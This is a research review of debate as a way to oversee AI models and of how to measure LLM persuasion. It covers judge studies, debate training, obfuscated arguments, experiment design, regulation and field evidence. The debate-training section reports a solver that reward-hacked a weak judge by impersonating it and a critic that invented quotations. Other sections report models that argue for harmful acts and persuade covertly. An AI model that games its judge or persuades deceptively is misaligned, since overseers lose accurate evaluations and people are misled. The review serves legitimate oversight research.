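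Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. In their version, one model proposes a solution and a critic, free to agree or disagree, comments on it. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. They compared debate with open consultancy on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. They measured the judge with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also read samples of the judges' replies to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself.

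| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

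Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the judges that checked the criticism were also the more capable ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later report by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

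### Reasoning models as judges of legal arguments

None of these studies shows whether a judge decides better when it reasons more. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, varied how much the judge reasoned. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed, and had four models write arguments for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups then decided the cases. Most of the set-ups came in pairs, with the same model reasoning more in one than in the other.

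The cases have no agreed right answer, so the researchers measured how much the choice of advocate affected the verdict. If two advocates win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ contests before a judge, the judge's persuadability is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so a judge that ignored the arguments would give each about half the wins and score close to 0. A judge that always sided with the same advocate would score 0.5.

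The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 91% of the time (scores of 0.13 to 0.41). In the log-odds model, skill alone gives the stronger advocate a lead of 0.5 to 2.3. A less skilled debater could therefore lose while defending the truth, which is why most experiments use two copies of the same model. GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, was the only one without reasoning training, but it was also older than the others.

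More reasoning made the large commercial judges slightly less persuadable in five of six comparisons, and several smaller judges more persuadable. The only statistically significant difference was that GPT-5-nano was more persuadable when it reasoned more. That isn't necessarily bad, because a judge can also get a low persuadability score by failing to tell a strong argument from a weak one. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-nano had the lowest overall score, but it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, compared with 31% when it reasoned more.

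Reasoning didn't remove this sensitivity to order in the other judges. Across all the set-ups, swapping the sides changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, and in seven of the ten pairs the version that reasoned more reversed its verdict slightly more often. Most of those differences are small enough to be noise. The study gives little reason to expect that reasoning alone will make a model a fairer judge.

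### Debate as a training method

The original proposal was to train models through debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of that approach. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which another model's verdict provides the reward. It is prone to reward hacking, where a model learns to get the reward without doing the task well.

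Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the single-model baseline, a solver wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the judge voted, and received a reward of $1 - r$. The same model played solver and critic. Both reasoned privately before writing, and the judge saw only the finished text.

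In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and it did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Persuasion outpaced accuracy here because training rewarded the solver for convincing a weak judge.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model trained on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates how certain the 2-point difference is.

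The critic also learned to persuade. Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded for objecting. In early trials without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy.

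Kenton and colleagues ran another experiment that bears directly on whether persuasion improves faster than accuracy. They trained models on only a fifth of the problems, then compared the models' rewards on those problems with their rewards on new ones. Learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than learning from an answer key. They think this is because a model can exploit the same weaknesses in a judge on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

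### Giving debaters more time to think

Nobody seems to have run the same debates with the debaters' thinking on and off. The nearest test comes from Arcadia Alignment, a research group studying whether models become "more compelling more quickly than they will become more accurate". They imitated training by sampling 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to each of 28 problems in programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles, then favouring the solutions that a weaker judge rated most highly. Stricter selection imitates more training.

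Selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone sometimes made them less accurate. Adding a critic largely prevented this on the programming and mathematics problems. Making the critic more persuasive by also selecting its best criticisms had no clear further effect.

As a control, the researchers removed the opponent and gave the solver extra thinking, about as long as the longest debate. Accuracy rose in all three areas, but strict selection still lowered it afterwards in two of them. So the extra reasoning improved the solutions but didn't protect the judge from being fooled. Debate did better than extra thinking on programming and puzzles, but worse on formal mathematics.

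The debaters ran with reasoning off to save money, and this seems to have hurt the critic. It often claimed to have found several flaws, retracted those claims, and only then found a real flaw, when the judge already had reason to doubt it. A critic that could reason privately first would presumably report only the real flaw. That would help an honest critic more than a dishonest one, which has no real flaw to find, but this is an untested guess.

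### False arguments too intricate to refute

The main objection to debate is that a false argument can be too long or complex to refute in time. Suppose the model arguing for Mercury presents a 200-step calculation of surface temperatures with a mistake in one step. Its opponent may be sure the result is wrong but fail to find the mistake before the debate ends. The opponent can tell the judge that there must be an error, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct calculation. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. In the log-odds model, complexity raises $d$ while the time limit keeps $h$ low.

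Better reasoning could make this worse or better, since it helps both with writing such a calculation and with finding the flaw in it. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models became better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Length alone can be a problem even without intent to deceive, as the padding experiments on small models showed. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a mathematics problem that several copies of a model discussed without a judge, and more of them moved to a wrong answer that came with longer reasoning. This is one case, and most debate experiments keep turns too short to test the objection properly.

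Theorists have responded with stricter rules. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. Prover–estimator debate is designed to counter obfuscated arguments. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. These guarantees depend on assumptions about the task and the players. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover–estimator game on long documents and report misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

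A different reply is to check small steps chosen at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this is enough for a person questioning a single model. If a false claim fails each check with probability $f$, it survives $k$ independent checks with probability

$$(1-f)^k$$

How well random checks work depends on $f$, the chance that one check finds the fault in a false claim. Some problems have a test that makes $f$ large. For example, a randomised test for multiplying two tables of numbers catches a wrong product at least half the time, so five tests all miss it at most about 3% of the time. But if a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks only one, a random check finds the fault 5% of the time, and 14 checks miss it about half the time. A random check is even less likely to find a single fault in the 200-step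 calculation. Checking can also lead to rejecting true claims. If one failed check is enough to reject a claim, a reviewer who gets each check right 97% of the time could wrongly reject a true claim in 46% of 20-check reviews.

Random checking therefore works when a false claim must lead to errors in many places, or when someone can restate it so that it does. If an argument has a single hidden flaw, the honest debater still has to find it. Zhang and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that their combined verdict was unreliable.

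### Choices for someone running a debate

Before relying on a model as judge, an organiser can test it on problems with known answers to see whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic writes. Several judges are better than one if they vote separately. In the study by Carro and colleagues, majority votes among people went from 43.1% right before the debate to 62.5% after it, and letting people discuss the case afterwards did not improve their accuracy. Making copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone, so an organiser could send the less confident verdicts for further review.

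Both sides in a debate need a length limit, or the longer text may win. But a critic with 100 words can't explain a subtle error well. More rounds aren't always worth adding. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases, so one criticism was enough. A reply from the solver is more useful when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to bluff.

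Debaters should have the same sources, and the judge needs a way to check those sources. Software that compares each quotation with the original would catch the invented quotations that Kenton and colleagues saw. If the judge has access to the whole source and time to read it, debate may add little.

**Signs of failure.** The most important one is a debater that wins more often while its accuracy on a hidden set of known answers falls. Others are visible in the transcripts:

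- The judge's explanations get shorter. In the single-model baseline they shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the solver learned to fool it.
- The critic never admits that a solution is correct.
- Bold type, capital letters and accusations replace specific objections.
- The verdict changes when the two sides swap places. An organiser can run every debate in both orders and treat a changed verdict as undecided.

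## Designing a persuasion test for reasoning models

The best experiment to show whether reasoning improves persuasion faster than accuracy would have one model argue for true and false claims in conversations with people. The model would think before its messages in only half of the conversations, and fact-checkers would check everything it says. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Anyone who does will also have to make smaller design decisions that can change which model looks most persuasive.

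Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. In one, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In others it defends a false answer, rewrites a text to make it more persuasive, or plays OpenAI's con-artist and codeword games. The researchers compared the tests by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation among the eight tests with stable results was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

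Random error explains little of this, since correcting for it raised the average only to 0.29. Most of the agreement came from the small models, which usually finished near the bottom. Among the five most capable models, the average correlation was 0.00. Five models are very few for a correlation, but safety rules mainly apply to models like these.

### Attempts, beliefs and behaviour

A test can record whether the model tries to persuade, whether the listener's belief changes, or what the listener then does.

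The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Costello and colleagues used to identify genuine persuasion attempts, measures only whether a model tries to persuade. FAR.AI's own summary, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, defends this choice by arguing that experiments on people are ethically difficult when the topic is harmful, and that an attempt that seems to fail may still influence someone more vulnerable.

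In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by FAR.AI in February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues told models to argue for plainly harmful acts such as violence and human trafficking. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried in 35% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one describing the task as a research study and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

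Gemini 3 Pro tried to argue for something harmful in about 90% of cases with low reasoning effort and about 25% with high effort, while the other two models stayed near zero at both settings. So more reasoning can make a model much less willing to make such arguments, but a result from one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

How refusals are counted matters even to an experimenter who only cares about skill. Suppose Gemini moved listeners by 10 points whenever it tried, with either low or high reasoning effort. If refusals count as zero, its average effect would be 9 points with low effort and 2.5 with high effort. More reasoning would seem to have made Gemini much less persuasive, when it had only made Gemini refuse more often.

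Dementaviciute and colleagues saw this problem in their data. When asked to support a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol instead corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its overall score. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the claim, the model succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models. Experimenters should therefore report attempts and success separately, including cases where the model quietly argues for the other side.

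In all of these tests, the model is told to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for persuasion that nobody had requested by simulating 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from Reddit questions about politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge. In the conversations without an instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 model turns contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 replies by people to the same Reddit posts.

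The figure for models is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, and it would be hard to give useful advice without either. The researchers note that using a technique doesn't make a message persuasive, and they didn't measure beliefs. The figure is also almost 100%, so it couldn't show whether reasoning leads to more persuasion. A count of techniques per message would have more room to rise.

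The audit does show that an instruction to persuade changes how models argue. Models given the instruction used framing (presenting facts in a way that favours one reading) 18 percentage points more often. They invited reflection nearly 18 points less often, in 3.7% of turns. A test that includes the instruction is therefore a poor guide to everyday conversations, and an experimenter who wants to study those needs a group of conversations without the instruction.

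The main outcome is usually belief change, and a fine scale makes small changes easier to detect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured support for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. On an index of three questions, a chatbot's hidden arguments had a small effect that just reached significance (one-sided p = 0.025). When the researchers recoded one question as a yes-or-no vote, the effect was 1 percentage point and no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.224).

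The choice of scale can change how the models rank. In the minimum-wage part of the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, Grok 4 was the least persuasive model on a five-point scale. When persuasion was measured by the share of people who took the model's side, Grok 4 ranked slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, though the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

Behaviour is harder to fake than an answer on a scale, but it usually costs more to measure and the stakes tend to be low, as with a donation from a £1 bonus. A cheaper safeguard is to ask people for their views again months later, because the first rating alone can't show whether someone's view has changed lastingly or they were just being polite. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a small effect remained after 5 to 10 months. They argue that none should have remained if people had merely been telling researchers what they wanted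 to hear.

### People or simulated listeners

A model can play the listener thousands of times at little cost, and nobody is harmed if it is persuaded of something dangerous. The choice of model also doesn't seem to matter too much. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced their usual listener, GPT-4.1 mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in two of the tests, the rankings stayed similar (correlations of 0.77 and 0.83).

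The character the listener model plays can matter more. The test about eating less meat used two simulated people, one hard to persuade and one easy. Their rankings of the fifteen models were weakly negatively correlated (−0.30), so the combined score hides how much a model's rank depends on the listener. Model listeners also respond to meaningless padding and to flat assertions from a supposed user, and there is no reason to assume that people respond the same way.

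Using the same model as persuader and listener is a particular danger in tests of reasoning. Three of the nine tests originally did this. If the experimenter turns thinking on for both, the persuader may become more persuasive, but the listener may also become harder to persuade, which was the more consistent effect of thinking in the quiz experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The two effects could cancel out. Keeping the listener fixed avoids this problem.

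Human listeners are better for the main result, and model listeners can be used to test prompts beforehand. People who sign up for paid studies aren't typical either, because they have agreed to pay attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that others might respond differently.

### Setting the reasoning effort

The test needs to compare the same model at two reasoning settings. Dementaviciute and colleagues left reasoning on for five of their models and off for three, and the other seven had no reasoning mode, so their rankings can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Users can no longer turn reasoning off in the leading commercial models, so an experimenter has to compare low effort with high effort or use a downloadable model that allows reasoning to be turned off. Comparing low with high effort may miss most of the effect if it comes mainly from the first few hundred tokens of reasoning.

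The reasoning setting doesn't guarantee how much the model will think, so the experimenter should record how many thinking tokens it actually uses. If the token counts barely differ between the two groups, finding no effect is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't affect persuasion.

Token limits can distort the results more. In the test where a model defends a wrong answer in a three-way debate, Dementaviciute and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per message. Limits like this cut some outputs short, particularly for models that reason before answering. The test was the least stable of the nine, and removing the limit produced a very different ranking (a correlation of 0.21 with the original). If a single limit covers both the thinking and the message, reasoning may appear to make a model less persuasive simply because its messages stop mid-sentence.

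Thinking also takes time, and a listener who waits a minute may find the reply more considered or may lose interest. The experimenter can rule out this effect by delaying the faster replies so that both groups wait equally long. The reasoning trace should stay hidden in both groups unless the experiment is testing its effect on listeners.

### Message length

If thinking makes messages longer, the test can be run both with length unrestricted and with length controlled. Leaving length unrestricted helps predict what a deployed model will do, because nobody will trim its messages there. Controlling length helps show whether thinking produces better arguments. If thinking gives the model an advantage only when length is unrestricted, that advantage comes from writing more.

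Matching the length is harder than it sounds, because models follow word limits only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for this day by day. If $E$ is the average length they wanted, $p_t$ the share of the data already collected and $M_t$ the average length so far, they told the model to aim for

$$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t M_t}{1 - p_t}$$

If the goal is an average of 54 words and the first 40% of the data averages 60, the new target for the rest is $(54 - 0.4 \times 60)/0.6 = 50$ words. The restricted models ended up within about a word of the debaters' average.

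This matches only the overall average length. Messages may be longer early in the experiment than later, so all groups have to run on the same days. Messages of equal length can also contain different numbers of claims, so the experimenter should count the claims.

### True and false sides

To measure the truth advantage, a test must randomly assign which side the model argues. Some listeners should hear the case for each claim and others the case against it. Otherwise, the model could look skilled at deception only because the false claims were unusually believable. Listeners should include both confident and unsure people, because testing only unsure people may understate the truth advantage for everyone else.

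Refusals make this comparison difficult because they occur mostly on the false side and may become more common with thinking. Leaving them out breaks the random assignment. A model may refuse the most absurd claims and argue for the plausible ones, which would inflate its measured persuasiveness. This could partly explain GPT-5.6 Sol's 91%. One remedy is to compare the two effort settings only on claims that the model made a real attempt to argue at both. Another, available only to developers, is to test a version of the model from before its safety training.

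The instructions for arguing true and false claims also have to match. If the model may invent evidence for false claims but not for true ones, the test measures the effect of that permission. Whether to allow invention depends on the threat being studied. A propagandist would allow it, while an ordinary company probably wouldn't.

### Checking every claim

Checking every claim in each conversation is better than checking a sample, such as the first five. Models seem to become less accurate as they add claims, so checking only the opening would overstate the accuracy of whichever version makes more claims. Checking every claim also gives the number of false claims per conversation.

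Automated checking makes this affordable, but a checker that makes more errors on one group than the other can make equally accurate groups look different. Suppose 80% of claims are accurate with thinking on and with it off, and the checker never rejects a true claim. It catches 90% of the false claims in the plain messages but only 70% in the thinking model's messages, because those come with precise figures and named sources. Measured accuracy is then 82% without thinking and 86% with it.

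To detect this, human fact-checkers can review a random sample of messages from every group without knowing which group each came from. They can also judge whether each message misleads as a whole, because checking claims one at a time would miss how the longer message about Mercury misleads.

### How many people it takes

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of listeners' final ratings and $\delta$ the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs

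$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. With a standard deviation of 20 points and an effect of 2 points, that is about 1,570 per group.

Asking whether reasoning helps the false side more than the true side takes four groups, because the quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

$$D = (E_F^{\text{on}} - E_F^{\text{off}}) - (E_T^{\text{on}} - E_T^{\text{off}})$$

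Here $E_F$ and $E_T$ are the persuasive effects for false and true claims, with thinking on or off. Each of the four averages has its own error, so the number of people per group doubles to 3,140. The total is 12,560 people, four times as many as in the simpler comparison.

The study by Velez and colleagues gives more realistic values of $\sigma$. One openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. One standard deviation was therefore about 1.36 points, or 34 points on a 0–100 scale. But the study's standard error implies that only about 17 points of variation remained after statistical adjustment, presumably because people's earlier answers predicted most of their later ones.

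| Standard deviation | People per group, thinking on against off | People in each of four groups, false against true side |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points (assumed) | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 34 points (unadjusted) | 4,540 | 9,070 |
| 17 points (adjusted) | 1,130 | 2,270 |

Asking people for their views beforehand and adjusting for them cuts the required sample by three quarters. The four-group test then needs about 9,100 people, somewhat more than the 6,923 listeners in the contest with expert persuaders. If the true effect is 1 point, the test needs four times as many people.

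Repeated measurements don't help as much as they appear to. Each model in the false-claim test wrote 1,320 paragraphs, but these covered only 120 questions with eleven persuasion strategies each. If $m$ results on the same question have a correlation of $r$, then $N$ results are worth about

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,320 paragraphs would be worth 220.

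A test that is too small usually reports no significant difference. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found the model more inclined to manipulate than its predecessor but found no evidence that it was more effective. Yet the average odds of changing a participant's belief had roughly doubled, and some of the error bars spanned almost the whole chart, so the results were compatible with both no change and a large increase in risk. By contrast, if a four-group test of the size calculated above found a difference of exactly zero, it would rule out a difference larger than about 1.4 points.

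### Company and EU rules

Developers and regulators disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which set out the dangerous capabilities the company would track, included persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the list and said it would deal with the risk by other means, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse.

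In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The threshold depends on capability and expected harm, so evidence that a model is willing to manipulate people isn't enough to determine whether it has reached the threshold.

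Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess their most capable models for several systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In late 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues still cited the 2025 versions of both the code and DeepMind's framework.

Because the tests agree so weakly, a company could meet an obligation to assess manipulation by using a test on which its model happens to score low. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore advise regulators to ask which tasks the company used, what it told the model to do and how it counted refusals. A low score might also come from safeguards that can be removed rather than a lack of skill. For a reasoning model, regulators should also ask about the effort setting. A company that tested Gemini 3 Pro only at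 high effort would have reported about a quarter as many harmful attempts as users could get at low effort.

### Laboratory effects and the wider world

By late 2026 some researchers doubted that laboratory results were a good guide to persuasion in the real world. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) argues that if superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, its effects should be visible by now, and they aren't. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet Democrats outperformed the polls in key races by about four points. In 2024 OpenAI reported on five covert influence operations that used its models, and none had gained a real audience.

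CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that some campaigns also tried chatbots that text with voters, sometimes to persuade them. According to Tadepalli, 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most 0.34% of all targeted voters. If a conversation moved each of these engaged voters by 10 points, the average effect across all targeted voters would be at most 0.034 points. If a model with better reasoning moved them by 12 points instead, that maximum would rise to 0.041.

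Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise sees attention as the bottleneck. He cites an estimate that suggests only a moderate saving from using language models: persuading one voter costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

Tadepalli's election evidence is weak, though. Most of the $187 million bought one-way advertisements, whereas the experiments tested conversations, and too many things affect an election for a polling error to reveal the effect of any one. The influence operations used models that are now old, and the operations OpenAI caught may have been clumsier than those it missed.

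The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is much better evidence. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the researchers assigned them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or a little over 1 point out of 100. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

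Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of users never saw basic income mentioned. But that doesn't fully explain the result, because adjusting for how many people received an argument only doubles the effect, to 0.068. The hidden arguments were also brief. The sentences naming basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Even so, users were more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

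Velez and colleagues don't conclude that AI persuasion is harmless. An effect this small could matter in a close election, and chatbots will have more opportunities to persuade as people consult them about more of their lives. A determined company could also train its model to persuade, whereas this experiment only gave the model a restrained instruction. But the researchers chose an issue on which people should be easy to persuade, and they paid participants to chat at least ten times a week.

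Attention is also a much smaller obstacle in some of the situations that worry safety researchers. A person who judges a debate between models, or decides whether to approve an AI agent's plan, has to read what the model writes, so a laboratory conversation may be a fair imitation of these situations. Tadepalli limits the argument to politics and social media, so it doesn't cover these cases.

A field experiment can't easily replace the laboratory test. If reasoning raised the hidden chatbot's effect by a fifth, the difference would be about 0.24 points, and detecting it would take nearly 80,000 people per group even with adjusted ratings. It is more practical to measure the effect of reasoning per conversation in the laboratory and use records of ordinary use to estimate how often such conversations happen. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American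 conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.
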